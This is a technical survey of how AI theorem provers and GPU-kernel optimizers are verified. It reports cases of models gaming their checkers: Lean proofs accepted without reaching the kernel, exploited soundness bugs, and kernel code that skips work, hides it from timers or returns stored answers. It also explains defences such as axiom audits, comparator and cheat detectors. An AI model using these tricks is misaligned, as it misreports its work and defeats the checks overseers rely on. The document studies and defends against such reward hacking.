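Even when a theorem is stated correctly, Lean can accept a proof that never reached the proof kernel, which is supposed to check it. At least three proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 were accepted this way, one on miniF2F and two on Putnam problems. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, a tactic that searches the library for a useful lemma failed to prove a goal without giving the usual warning, and a separate error then stopped Lean before it passed the theorem to the kernel. Lean's developers fixed the bug in version 4.20.0.

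Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that provers trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that raises their reward. Three proofs are not enough to tell whether training reinforced the trick or the model found it by chance. Later counts suggest that the trick was not an isolated accident. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, checked every compiled proof for a hidden dependence on `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof. The table shows how many of the smaller DeepSeek prover's apparent successes on Putnam problems they removed for this reason.

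| Attempts per problem | Independent attempts | Tree search |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4 | 11 |
| 128 | 8 | 19 |

Vamshi and Yang do not attribute the higher numbers to the tree search, but the numbers are large compared with the prover's real abilities. Its published score with 32 attempts is 1.4%, or about nine problems, according to *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), the Chinese company Meituan's report on its own prover. When correct proofs are this rare, even a few false accepts sharply lower the purity.

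Meituan's developers had to guard against cheating when they trained their prover. A submission might change the theorem or its conditions, add an axiom of its own, or alter the context in which Lean compiles the file. They wrote a program that parses the submitted code and compares it strictly with the original statement. A submission that compiles but fails this comparison does not count as a proof.

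That comparison protects only the formal statement. Meituan relies on a language model to judge whether the formal statement matches the original prose. The developers also used their own model's translations to replace benchmark statements that seemed wrong, which makes their scores harder to compare with those of other provers.

Another loophole became public in September 2026. Some Lean proofs rely on the output of compiled code to save time, so readers have to trust the compiler as well as the proof kernel. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a function for cutting up text whose compiled version gave a different result from its logical definition. The company combined the two results into a contradiction and used it to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem.

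The company's researchers had found the mismatch while testing GPT-5.6 as a code reviewer. Lean contributors merged a fix for the most urgent part, a memory fault, about three hours after the report, and removed the rest of the mismatch within five days. The proof kernel had worked correctly. Lean can also list the axioms a theorem depends on, and the list for this theorem included an extra axiom showing that it relied on compiled code.

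### Bugs in the proof kernel

The most serious failure is a soundness bug, which lets the proof kernel accept a false statement. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI assistance and containing no `sorry`. The conjecture states that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* reports that the disproof passed both Lean and Nanoda, an independent program for checking Lean proofs.

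The disproof exploited an error in how the proof kernel handled nested data types, such as a tree whose definition involves a list of smaller trees. The kernel skipped part of its checking for some of these definitions. Nanoda did not have this bug. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026), it had an unrelated bug that someone else had reported shortly before, and Kumar built a proof that exploited both bugs.

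Two independent proof checkers protect well against accidents, because a mistaken proof would pass only if it happened to trigger unrelated bugs in both. They protect less well against someone who searches for a bug in each, as a model in training might do if its reward depended on passing both checkers.

According to Lean's developers, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, on July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it, and the developers pushed a fix one hour later.

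Patrick Hulin had found another soundness bug that summer with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developers fixed it in *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (The Lean Language Reference, 2026). *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* (The Lean Language Reference, 2026) lists fixes for five soundness bugs, including these two, and for a possible sixth. Other proof assistants, including Isabelle, have also had soundness bugs, as Machine Logic points out.

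Exploiting Hulin's or Kumar's bug required a metaprogram, a program that runs inside Lean while it processes a file and can construct definitions no ordinary proof would contain. A mathematician is unlikely to trigger either bug by mistake. AI makes such tricks easier to find, but it also helps people who look for bugs to report them. Hulin's bug, Kumar's disproof and the Trail of Bits loophole were all found with AI assistance within a few months.

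### Audits, comparator and independent checkers

The quickest defence is an axiom audit, which checks Lean's list of the axioms a proof depends on. Normal mathematics uses at most three, which are the axiom of choice and axioms about logical equivalence and equality in quotients. If the list contains anything else, the proof may have a gap, an invented axiom or a step that relies on compiled code. Vamshi and Yang's examination was an axiom audit. But the audit doesn't show whether the prover has changed the theorem.

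A tool called comparator goes further by checking that the submitted theorem matches the statement in a trusted file and uses only permitted axioms. It then has the proof kernel recheck every definition and proof, separately from the process that compiled the submission. Hulin's bug worked only inside that process, so comparator would have caught it. But two of the five soundness bugs in the August list, including the one behind the Collatz disproof, still worked when the kernel ran separately. To catch those, users also needed an independent checker such as Nanoda, and for Kumar's proof they needed a version of Nanoda without its own bug.

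These extra checks take time. *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster service from Axiom Math, which has handled more than 500 million requests. The service rejects proofs that have gaps, use unapproved axioms or alter the theorem, but it does not recheck every definition from scratch. On 1,000 real requests, it took a median of under a second, and comparator took 99 times as long.

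A hundredfold difference in checking time hardly matters for one famous theorem, but it matters in training. If the faster service takes half a second per proof, checking STP's 241 million proofs one after another would take about four years with that service and nearly 400 with comparator. A company can divide the work among many machines, but it still has to pay for a hundred times as much computation.

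The faster check allows a metaprogram to insert unchecked definitions. Xin and colleagues consider this rare in AI-written proofs. That may be true when a model is only trying to prove a theorem, but they also warn that a lax verifier would train a model to game its reward, and this gap could have the same effect. A sensible compromise is to use the faster check for most attempts and comparator for a random sample.

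| Defence | What it catches | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Axiom audit | Hidden gaps, invented axioms, reliance on compiled code | Altered theorems, inserted definitions, bugs in the proof kernel |
| Axiom Math's service | Also altered theorems | Inserted definitions, bugs in the proof kernel |
| Comparator | Also inserted definitions | Some bugs in the proof kernel |
| Comparator and an independent checker | Also most bugs in the proof kernel | Separate bugs in both checkers, exploited together |

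None of these defences can detect a mistake in the trusted statement, and such mistakes are the hardest to repair. Lean's developers can fix a software bug once for every user, which took them between an hour and five days in the cases above. Anyone can then recheck an old proof by recompiling it. A wrong statement affects a single theorem, and somebody who understands both the mathematics and Lean has to find it. Corrections do help, though. ProofNet originally had five certified errors among its 371 problems, and a corrected version has one.

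OpenAI's October release allows a rough comparison between papers with Lean code and papers without it. Buzzard notes that none of the three papers OpenAI retracted because of a sign error had Lean code. This is weak evidence for formal checking, because about 55% of the papers in the release had no Lean code, so three papers chosen at random would all lack it about one time in six. Buzzard has no reason to expect the other formalizations to fail his tests, but nobody has yet run the tests on many of them.

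A false accept during training is harder to undo than one in a finished proof. If a model has learned to exploit a loophole in Lean, fixing the loophole removes the reward for exploiting it but doesn't change the model's parameters. Its developers would have to train it further to remove the behavior or return to an earlier version.

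## Automated optimization of GPU kernels and compilers

Writing fast GPU kernels is the part of machine learning engineering that most resembles theorem proving. A program can grade an attempt within seconds, so companies can train models on the task, or let agents search for days, without human graders. This program is less reliable than Lean, but it also measures how good a correct answer is, which Lean can't do.

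### What a GPU kernel does

Training a language model means repeating a small set of operations, such as multiplying matrices or rescaling their entries. A GPU kernel is a program that carries out one of these operations on a GPU's many small processors at once. Training a large model occupies thousands of GPUs for weeks, so faster kernels make it cheaper.

Many kernels spend more time moving numbers than calculating with them. Suppose one kernel adds a constant to every entry of a one-gigabyte array, and a second replaces negative sums with 0. The first reads the array from memory and writes the sums back, and the second reads the sums and writes the result, so together they move four gigabytes. A fused kernel does both calculations while each number is on the chip, so it moves two gigabytes. Nvidia's B200 processor moves at most 8 terabytes per second, so fusion reduces the minimum time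 from 0.5 to 0.25 milliseconds.

Finding such improvements can take experts years. The best-known fused kernel, FlashAttention, speeds up attention, the operation a language model uses to relate words to each other. It appeared in 2022, five years after the model design it was built for, and adapting it to Nvidia's next generation of processors took two more years, according to *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025).

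### Testing and timing a kernel

In each of KernelBench's 250 tasks, a model has to write a faster replacement for a short PyTorch program. The program is a single operation in 100 tasks, a sequence of operations in another 100, and a complete neural network in the remaining 50. The benchmark runs the original and the replacement on five random inputs and compares their outputs. It also times both repeatedly and calculates the speedup as the original's time divided by the replacement's.

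The benchmark's measure, fast_p, is the share of tasks on which the new program is correct and has a speedup greater than p. Here is a made-up example with five tasks:

| Task | Correct output | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 2.4 |
| B | Yes | 1.1 |
| C | Yes | 0.7 |
| D | No | 6.0 |
| E | Does not compile | – |

Three of the five programs are correct, so fast_0 is 60%. Two of those beat PyTorch, so fast_1 is 40%, and fast_2 is 20%. Program D is incorrect, so it doesn't count toward any of these scores, however fast it is. In early 2025, the best models had a fast_1 of 12% on single operations, 36% on sequences of operations and 12% on complete networks.

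The verifier can't require a kernel's output to match PyTorch's exactly, because computers round. On a machine that keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A fast kernel often adds numbers in a different order from PyTorch, so the verifier has to accept differences up to some tolerance, which somebody has to choose. *The FM Agent* (2025), which describes a system for writing code, tightened KernelBench's tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001. One KernelBench problem spreads a total of 1 over 393,216 numbers, each around 0.0000025. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, point out that an output of all zeros would pass for this problem at a tolerance of 0.01.

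Timing can also introduce errors. Agarwal and colleagues at first used a timing loop that left the processor idle between trials, which slowed its clock and led them to withdraw a real speedup. When they later retimed all the apparent speedups under cleaner conditions, three disappeared.

Lean avoids these difficulties because a proof covers every case and involves no rounding or timing. The advantage of kernels over proofs is their continuous score, which helps only if it measures something worthwhile.

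### Weak baselines and the hardware's limit

Speedups are measured against a baseline, so a slow baseline inflates them. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) turned on a setting called TF32 in the PyTorch programs that KernelBench uses for comparison. TF32, which Nvidia's processors have offered since 2020, lets matrix multiplications run on faster circuits at slightly lower precision. When the baseline didn't use these circuits, a model's code could gain a large speedup just by turning them on. On sequences of operations, the change reduced the average speedup of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 1.67 to 0.88.

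Zhang, Yu and colleagues also tested the code on negative, larger and smaller inputs. With both changes, GPT-5.5's average over all tasks fell from 1.43 to 0.88, and none of the seven models beat PyTorch on average. Each model had five independent tries per task and no chance to revise its code, so these figures understate what an agent can do. They also measured memory use, which fast_p doesn't measure, and found that 28% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels needed more memory than PyTorch.

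Nvidia's SOL-ExecBench compares kernels with the hardware's limit as well as with other software. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, took its 235 problems from 124 AI models. For each one, they calculate the shortest time the processor could possibly need:

T_SOL = max(operations / peak arithmetic rate, bytes moved / memory bandwidth)

SOL stands for "speed of light". For the fused kernel above, memory sets the limit, at 0.25 milliseconds. If T_b is the time of a baseline program and T_k the time of the new kernel, the score is

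S = (T_b − T_SOL) / ((T_k − T_SOL) + (T_b − T_SOL))

A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and a kernel at the limit scores 1. In the example, if the baseline takes 0.5 milliseconds, a kernel that takes 0.375 milliseconds scores 0.67. When a kernel appears to run faster than the hardware limit, Lin and colleagues look for a mistake in the limit or for cheating.

The score still depends on the baseline. A kernel that takes 0.5 milliseconds, twice the limit, would score 0.5 against a baseline of 0.5 milliseconds but 0.9 against a baseline of 2.5 milliseconds. Lin and colleagues therefore had AI agents optimize the baselines first. To reduce noise, they fixed the processor's clock speed, cleared its cache before each run and averaged 150 timed runs.

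### Reinforcement learning with CUDA Agent

In *CUDA Agent*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Seed1.6, ByteDance's 230-billion-parameter model, to write GPU kernels. To make the 6,000 training problems, they collected operations from PyTorch and another library and had a language model combine up to five at a time. They left out problems with random or constant outputs and those too similar to KernelBench tasks. In each attempt, Seed1.6 could compile, test, time and revise its code for up to 150 turns. KernelZero also applied reinforcement learning to writing GPU kernels, but with a much smaller model.

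They compared each result with ordinary PyTorch and with torch.compile, PyTorch's compiler, which fuses some operations. A wrong kernel scored −1 and a correct one scored 1, rising to 2 if it took over 5% less time than ordinary PyTorch and to 3 if it also beat torch.compile by that margin.

| Model | Tasks on which it beat torch.compile | Average speedup over torch.compile |
|---|---|---|
| Seed1.6 before training | 27.2% | 0.69 |
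| Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.4% | 1.46 |
| Seed1.6 trained with the speedup itself as reward | 60.4% | 1.25 |
| CUDA Agent | 96.8% | 2.11 |

The third row shows a limit to the advantage of a continuous score. Dai and colleagues explain that some operations can be sped up much more than others, so rewarding the speedup itself favours easy problems and outliers. Rough grades worked better for training across thousands of different problems, but the exact running time is still useful for choosing between two kernels for the same problem.

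Training was also unstable at first, and performance collapsed after 17 steps. Dai and colleagues attribute the collapse to the rarity of CUDA code, which made up less than 0.01% of the model's original training data. They solved the problem by first training the model on single attempts and then on its own successful transcripts. The full run then lasted 150 steps, with 128 graphics processors set aside for testing and timing.

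### CompoundingKernel and the supply of measurements

*CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang et al., 2026), a system from Amazon, relied on search and left the model's parameters unchanged. Every agent was a copy of Claude Opus 5.5. For each problem, a controller agent read an archive of all the correct kernels found so far, picked one to build on and proposed a change, such as replacing one part with a different design. Another agent then edited, compiled and timed the code until it had a correct kernel, which was added to the archive. More than a thousand agents ran at once.

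On November 11, 2026, the system ranked first on all three SOL-ExecBench leaderboards it had publicly entered. Its kernels for the 209 problems on those leaderboards were on average 4.40 times as fast as the benchmark's baseline, although two were slower than the baseline. All 235 kernels passed the site's correctness tests. A day earlier, when the official speedup was 4.47, Qu and colleagues had measured the kernels on their own processors at 11.2 times the speed of torch.compile. They attribute the gap to a faster clock (a factor of 1.19) and a slower baseline (a factor of 2.11).

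Keeping slow kernels in the archive proved useful. On one problem, the best kernel was 9.71 times as fast as the baseline when the controller ordered a new design for its attention step. The first version of the new design ran at 1.52 times the baseline speed, and the second at 7.10 times. A third agent moved the new attention code into the best kernel at that point and reached 13.97 times, and later descendants reached 27.36 times. A search that kept only the current best would have dropped the new design after its first test. For about a third of the problems, the final kernel had an ancestor that was more than 10% slower than the best kernel at the time.

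The main limit on the search was how quickly the system could take reliable measurements. Timing a kernel requires exclusive use of a GPU, because another program running on it would distort the result. Early in the run, agents had reserved every GPU and about five more requests were waiting for each, yet the GPUs were busy only 13% of the time. Each reservation also covered compiling the code, which doesn't need a GPU, and 12 to 15 seconds of startup. After Qu and colleagues moved compilation out of the reserved time and made several other changes, the system evaluated 3.6 times as many kernels per hour on the same GPUs.

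A separate experiment supports this interpretation. Qu and colleagues compared their controller with a fixed formula for choosing which kernel to develop next, from the same family as the rule in AlphaProof's tree search. The controller had the better kernel on 35 of 38 problems after equal time, but on only 15 after an equal number of attempts. Its choices were no better than the formula's, but it made 2.4 times as many correct attempts in the same time. In another test, requiring agents to read reference material on kernel writing gave no measurable benefit.

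The conclusion is tentative, because Qu and colleagues changed several things at once and never varied the number of agents. But if measurements that take seconds can delay a thousand agents, training runs that take hours should delay them far more. A company that could run a million copies of an AI researcher would still need processors to test their ideas.

### Comparisons with expert kernels

Gains are smaller on kernels that experts have already worked hard to optimize. *AVO* (2026) describes an agent that spent seven days improving an attention kernel for Nvidia's newest processors. The resulting kernel was up to 3.5% faster than the version in Nvidia's library and up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4. Adapting it to a related form of attention took another 30 minutes, whereas people once needed two years to move FlashAttention to new hardware.

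In *MaxKernel*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested Google's system for writing kernels for its TPU chips. For eight production kernels that engineers had also written by hand, they report an average speedup of 2.32x over the reference code, compared with 2.02x for the engineers. Their detailed results give 2.69x and 2.43x for what seems to be the same comparison, and they don't explain the discrepancy.

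MaxKernel is ahead on both pairs of figures, but in the detailed results its lead depends on one kernel, for paged attention, where it reached 6.74 and the engineers reached 2.41. Without that kernel, the engineers lead by 2.43 to 2.36. On a related kernel, the engineers reached 4.65 and MaxKernel 1.42. Eight kernels are too few to settle which is better in general, but they show AI competing with specialists on code that companies use.

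Feedback from the hardware accounts for much of MaxKernel's success. *JAXBench* (2026) is a set of 50 TPU tasks that includes these eight. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote correct code for 10 of the 50 when given 100 independent tries per task and no feedback. It solved all 50, with an average speedup of 1.62x, when it could test and time its code over five parallel runs of five rounds each. On a few tasks, the tests allowed errors of up to 0.1, ten times the usual tolerance.

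### Compilers and superoptimization

A compiler translates a program into instructions for a processor and improves it in passes, each of which makes one kind of change, such as removing a repeated calculation. The best choice and order of passes vary from program to program, because one pass can create or destroy an opportunity for another. A model can learn to choose and order the passes, with running time as its score. As long as every pass preserves the program's meaning, a bad choice only makes the program slower, so training the model needs no correctness test.

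The machine learning compilers Halide, TVM and Ansor similarly separate what a program calculates from how the hardware schedules the work, then search for a good schedule. Wang and colleagues note that these tools still require either expert knowledge or a search that takes a lot of computation.

Superoptimization searches for the fastest program with the same behavior as the original, and isn't limited to known compiler passes. *SuperCoder* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a seven-billion-parameter model to rewrite code that gcc, a standard compiler, had already compiled at a high optimization setting. Training raised the model's share of correct programs from 61.4% to 95.0% and its average speedup from 1.10 to 1.46 times. However, programs counted as correct if they passed tests, and even a 5% failure rate would make a compiler useless.

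Speedups can also depend on the machine used to measure them. *HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari et al., 2026) had agents optimize scientific and machine learning code, then ran the optimized programs on a second machine. Between 93% and 99% of the programs without device-specific code remained correct, and the programs with the largest speedups were mostly the same on both machines.

### Proving that optimized code is equivalent

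Translation validation proves, rather than tests, that an optimized program is a valid replacement for the original. Users therefore don't have to trust the optimizer, just as they don't have to trust the search that found a Lean proof.

A replacement program is valid, roughly, if it gives the same result as the original wherever the original has a defined one. This condition is called refinement. In C, for example, adding 1 to the largest possible signed integer has no defined result, so a compiler may replace the test x + 1 > x with "true". The reverse replacement would be wrong, because "true" always has a defined value and x + 1 > x does not.

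Alive2 is the standard tool for checking optimizations in LLVM, a widely used compiler framework. It automatically proves refinement, meaning that the optimized code behaves only in ways the original allows. Its proofs cover only numbers of a fixed size and a limited number of loop iterations, and it can time out on complicated code. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model writes the difficult parts of the proofs. The system searches for a proof and a counterexample at the same time, and Lean's proof kernel checks whichever it finds first. It proved all 74 valid optimizations it was given and refuted 73 of the 74 invalid ones.

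Such a proof shows that an optimization is correct, but not that it makes code faster. LLVM's developers require both, according to *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?* (2026), and they can estimate the speedup with a tool that predicts how many processor cycles the new code will take.

Proofs about GPU kernels are newer. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) presented the first program that can prove two GPU kernels equivalent. *ProofWright* (2025) used language models to prove 74% of a set of AI-written kernels free of memory errors and data races, at about three minutes per kernel. A data race occurs when one part of a kernel overwrites a number that another part may still be reading. Tests can miss it because the read may always come first on the processor they run on.

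*LARK* (Zhang, Nie et al., 2026) proves in Lean that a GPU kernel computes the same function as its PyTorch program. People review a formal description of the processor's operations once, and language models then write a proof for each kernel. The system verified nine of ten kernels from software that companies use to run language models and found a previously unknown data race in the tenth.

The proofs treat numbers as exact, so a separate test still has to check rounding errors. They also don't rule out the program writing outside its reserved memory. The fastest kernels are currently among the hardest to verify exactly. When Qu and colleagues looked for a way to prove their own kernels correct, none of the formal tools they examined covered the newest Nvidia instructions, which appear in about three-quarters of those kernels. These kernels are typically 7,000 lines long, so people can't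 review them all by hand either.

### From a faster kernel to faster training

If a kernel takes a share s of training time and becomes σ times as fast, total training time falls by a fraction s(1 − 1/σ). This is a form of Amdahl's law. The table gives the savings for several shares and speedups.

| Share of training time | 1.035 times as fast | 1.235 times as fast | 4.40 times as fast | Infinitely fast |
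|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 3.9% | 5% |
| 16.1% | 0.5% | 3.1% | 12.4% | 16.1% |
| 64.4% | 2.2% | 12.3% | 49.8% | 64.4% |

Agarwal and colleagues measured where the time goes when a language model with 14 billion parameters trains on Nvidia's A100 processors. Matrix multiplication and attention took 64.4%, and expert-tuned libraries already handle both. Updating the parameters took another 18.2% and already ran as fast as memory allowed. Only 16.1% went into operations that the researchers considered open to improvement.

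In their tests, GPT-5.6 beat the fastest available baseline on a little over a third of single operations, with a median speedup of 1.235. If it sped up 37% of the 16.1% of training time by that factor, training would take 0.161 × 0.37 × (1 − 1/1.235), or about 1.1%, less time. That would save about $1 million on a $100 million training run but would hardly change the pace of research. If CompoundingKernel's factor of 4.40 applied to the entire 16.1%, the reduction would be 12.4%, which would make training 1.14 times as fast.

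A small improvement to the largest share can save more than a large improvement elsewhere. Making all the matrix multiplication and attention 3.5% faster, the margin by which AVO's attention kernel beat Nvidia's, would save 2.2%, twice as much as GPT-5.6's kernels. The shares also vary with the model and the hardware. In training a recommendation system, 41.9% of the time was open to improvement. The share open to improvement is probably higher for language models too when they run on new processors, because tuning libraries for new hardware takes time.

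Speedups also shrink in tests on complete networks. *KernelOPT* (Poddar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) kept Nvidia's library kernels and had agents improve only the code that torch.compile generates. The average speedup over torch.compile was 1.40 for single operations, 1.15 for sequences and 1.07 for complete networks.

Agents can also tune the whole training run. In *ATTUNE* (2026), they adjusted settings such as how to divide a model among processors, and measured throughput, the amount of training completed per second. Compared with each model's public recipe, throughput rose by 150% to 172% in three searches on MiniMax-M2 and by 11% on Llama-3.1-405B, but did not improve on Mixtral-8x22B. The public recipe for MiniMax-M2 was evidently a weak baseline, though anyone who was using it would still benefit from the speedup. Measuring the whole run avoids converting a kernel's speedup into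 training time, but it takes far more compute than timing one kernel. Each search on MiniMax-M2 took around 200 processor-hours.

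## How code optimizers cheat correctness tests and timers

In February 2025 the Japanese startup Sakana AI released the AI CUDA Engineer, a system for writing faster GPU kernels to replace existing programs. Within days, outsiders found that some of its kernels did not do the work of the programs they were meant to replace.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

The AI CUDA Engineer had several language models translate PyTorch programs into CUDA, then improve the results over many rounds by editing and combining earlier versions. Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *The AI CUDA Engineer*, tested it on KernelBench's 250 tasks and reported a median speedup of 1.34 times over PyTorch. Two larger figures attracted more attention. Sakana claimed that its kernels ran common operations 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch (Halfacree, 2025, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance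 Gains*), and Lange and colleagues' project page listed a 381-fold speedup for instance normalization, which rescales a network's intermediate results.

That figure was suspicious in itself. No kernel can run faster than the hardware allows, so for the figure to be correct, PyTorch's version would have had to run at less than 0.3% of the hardware's maximum speed.

Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training* reports that users on X tried the system and one measured a threefold slowdown. Lucas Beyer of OpenAI traced the problem to a subtle error in the code, and Sakana then apologized. In a statement quoted by Halfacree, the company said the system had exploited a memory flaw in the testing program, which let it skip the correctness check for some kernels. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes a cheat of this kind, in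 which the program computes nothing and the test reads its "output" from memory that still holds the reference program's correct answer.

Sakana had known about the risk. Before the release, it had thrown out some early results because the system had reused output from a PyTorch run, but Sakana missed another cheat.

Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"* reports Ha's revised estimate of a 10% to 100% speedup. The original median speedup of 1.34x lies within that range, so the typical result may have been roughly right even though the headline numbers were badly wrong. Sakana had also published more than 17,000 of the kernels as a "verified" dataset, partly for training other models. Those models could have learned from any kernels that had wrongly passed verification. Later in 2025, the company released robust-kbench, a stricter benchmark whose criteria are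 meant to stop models from exploiting its settings, along with the paper *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*.

### Three kinds of cheating

Verifier exploitation, a form of reward hacking, means getting a high score from a verifier without doing the intended task. In kernel optimization, a program can skip the work, do it where the timer doesn't measure it, or reuse an earlier answer.

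*Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (Tehrani, Emara and colleagues, 2026) reports six types of cheat. In all six, PyTorch computes the right answer, so comparing outputs can't expose the cheat. The simplest program just calls PyTorch's own operation. Another also passes the result through a kernel that copies it unchanged, and a third uses kernels that add 0 or multiply by 1. The other three contain a real kernel but discard its output, put it in a branch that never runs, or never call it.

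Such programs are no faster than PyTorch, but the reward can still favour them. Tehrani and colleagues give a wrong kernel a reward of 0 and a correct one a reward of σ(1 + s − 1.8), where s is the speedup over torch.compile and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A program that calls PyTorch and roughly matches torch.compile gets 0.55, while a kernel twice as fast as torch.compile gets 0.77. However, GPT-5 initially wrote correct kernels in only 43.7% of single attempts. Even if every correct kernel were that fast, honest attempts would average 0.34, so without a check for cheating, calling PyTorch would earn more reward.

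The other two kinds exploit how benchmarks measure time. A GPU works through queues of operations while the main program keeps running, so a program can put work in a queue that the timer doesn't record. Some programs replace the timing function. Because benchmarks run each kernel many times to average out noise, a program can also calculate the answer once, store it and return the stored copy in the timed runs.

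Lin and colleagues counted the cheats they detected while their agents were writing baselines for SOL-ExecBench.

| Kind | Cheat | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding the work | Calculating at lower precision than the task requires | 259 | 6.4% |
| Hiding work from the timer | Replacing timing functions | 134 | 3.3% |
| Hiding work from the timer | Using an unrecorded queue | 100 | 2.5% |
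| Reusing answers | Returning stored output | 67 | 1.6% |
| Various | Rarer cheats | 29 | 0.7% |

The most common cheat, computing at lower precision, is also the most debatable, because whether a shortcut counts as cheating depends on the specification. Lin and colleagues allow lower precision if the result stays within a tight tolerance, and Nvidia's TF32 setting, which also reduces precision, is standard practice.

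Sometimes the specification is wrong. One pattern in KernelBench was to take the mean of a softmax, which turns n numbers into n positive numbers that sum to 1. The mean is therefore always 1/n, so a program that returns 1/n without reading its input is correct. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, dropped 43 KernelBench tasks for this and other defects. These tasks are like mistranslated theorems that have trivial proofs.

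### Training with and without a check

In *DR. KERNEL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how cheating affects training. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model to write Triton kernels, once with a check for cheating and once without. The check records which kernels run on the GPU and rejects any program that runs none of its own. When they graded both versions using the check, the version trained without it stopped improving after about 50 training steps, while the other kept improving.

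Training with the check also made cheating rarer. In a larger, 14-billion-parameter model, the share of cheating kernels on KernelBench's Level 2 fell from about 20% to 3%. On Level 1, the share was 1.7%, compared with about 10% for AutoTriton, an earlier model. AutoTriton's training had required only that the code contain the marker that declares a Triton kernel, so a kernel that never ran could qualify.

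The table shows the share of Level 2 attempts that were correct and reached each speed. Training for the Dr. Kernel models also included other improvements, so the check explains only part of their gains.

| Model | At least as fast as PyTorch | At least 1.2 times as fast as PyTorch | At least 1.2 times as fast as torch.compile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-billion model before reinforcement learning | 8.8% | 5.6% | – |
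| AutoTriton | 30.6% | 9.2% | – |
| Dr. Kernel, 8 billion | 46.0% | 20.0% | 0.8% |
| Dr. Kernel, 14 billion | 49.2% | 25.6% | 1.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.0% | 26.7% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5 | 46.7% | 28.6% | 3.6% |

The drop from the first column to the second is partly due to what Liu and colleagues call lazy optimization. In one example, the model wrote a kernel for a final summation and left everything else to PyTorch. This isn't cheating, since the kernel was correct and did run, but it is almost useless because the kernel accounted for only 0.014% of the GPU time.

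The reward explains why a model would settle for such kernels. A wrong kernel earned 0 and a correct one earned 1 plus its speedup, so a lazy kernel earned about 2.0 and one that ran 1.2 times as fast earned 2.2. If lazy kernels always work, trying for the faster kernel has a higher expected reward only if it succeeds more than about 91% of the time.

Liu and colleagues first suspected unstable training, but correcting the instability didn't raise the fraction of kernels that reached a speedup of 1.2. They then added the kernel's share of GPU time to the reward and discarded training examples in which that share was below 30%. In one of their better examples, the share was 86%. Such a kernel would earn a reward of 3.06 at a speedup of 1.2, so the attempt would be worthwhile at a success rate of 65%. These changes raised the scores in the second column substantially. The scores are much lower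 in the last column, where the comparison is with an optimizing compiler.

### Repairs and their costs

Testing on new random inputs catches programs that return stored answers, and it adds little running time. Each extra trial requires one more run of the original program and the optimized one, and the current KernelBench sizes its simpler tasks to take between 1 and 15 milliseconds. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab also added inputs from several probability distributions, because tests that draw only from the usual bell curve can miss numerical bugs. Lin and colleagues copy the inputs to a new place in memory before each timed run, so that a program can't use the address to identify inputs from earlier runs.

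Clearing the cache before each timed run means overwriting 256 megabytes, which takes about 0.03 milliseconds at the B200's full memory bandwidth, or 5 milliseconds over 150 runs.

Timing each program in isolation takes far longer, because each one needs its own process. The startup time that slowed CompoundingKernel was thousands of times longer than a typical kernel's run time.

Tehrani and colleagues add a code review in two stages. A simple program first traces whether the submission can ever reach its own kernel, which takes almost no time. GPT-5 then reads each submission that passes, using a list of known cheats and a category for new ones. They also store test results and reuse them for duplicate submissions, which avoided 227.6 hours of testing in three weeks.

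A reviewing model can also be wrong. Lin and colleagues found submissions that contained precompiled machine code, which a reader of the source can't inspect. Liu and colleagues consider reviewing models too imprecise and rely on running the code instead. For kernels that will serve as new baselines, Lin and colleagues add a human review.

Some repairs also rule out honest work. SOL-ExecBench forbids extra queues altogether, although a legitimate kernel may use them to run operations in parallel.

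Comparing a measured time with the hardware's limit takes no GPU time. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations, and Nvidia's H100 can do at most 990 trillion per second at the usual precision, so any time below 0.138 milliseconds is impossible. This comparison can miss cheating, though, because a program that skips half its work may still take longer than that.

### Proof instead of tests

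A proof of correctness is the strongest fix because it covers every input. In a March 2026 talk, de Moura described how a general-purpose AI model translated zlib, a compression library written in C, into Lean. The new version passed the test suite, and the model then proved that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original at every compression level.

However, the theorem doesn't require the compressed data to be smaller than the original. A compressor and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged would satisfy it too. Tests and measurements are still needed for whatever the specification leaves out, including speed.

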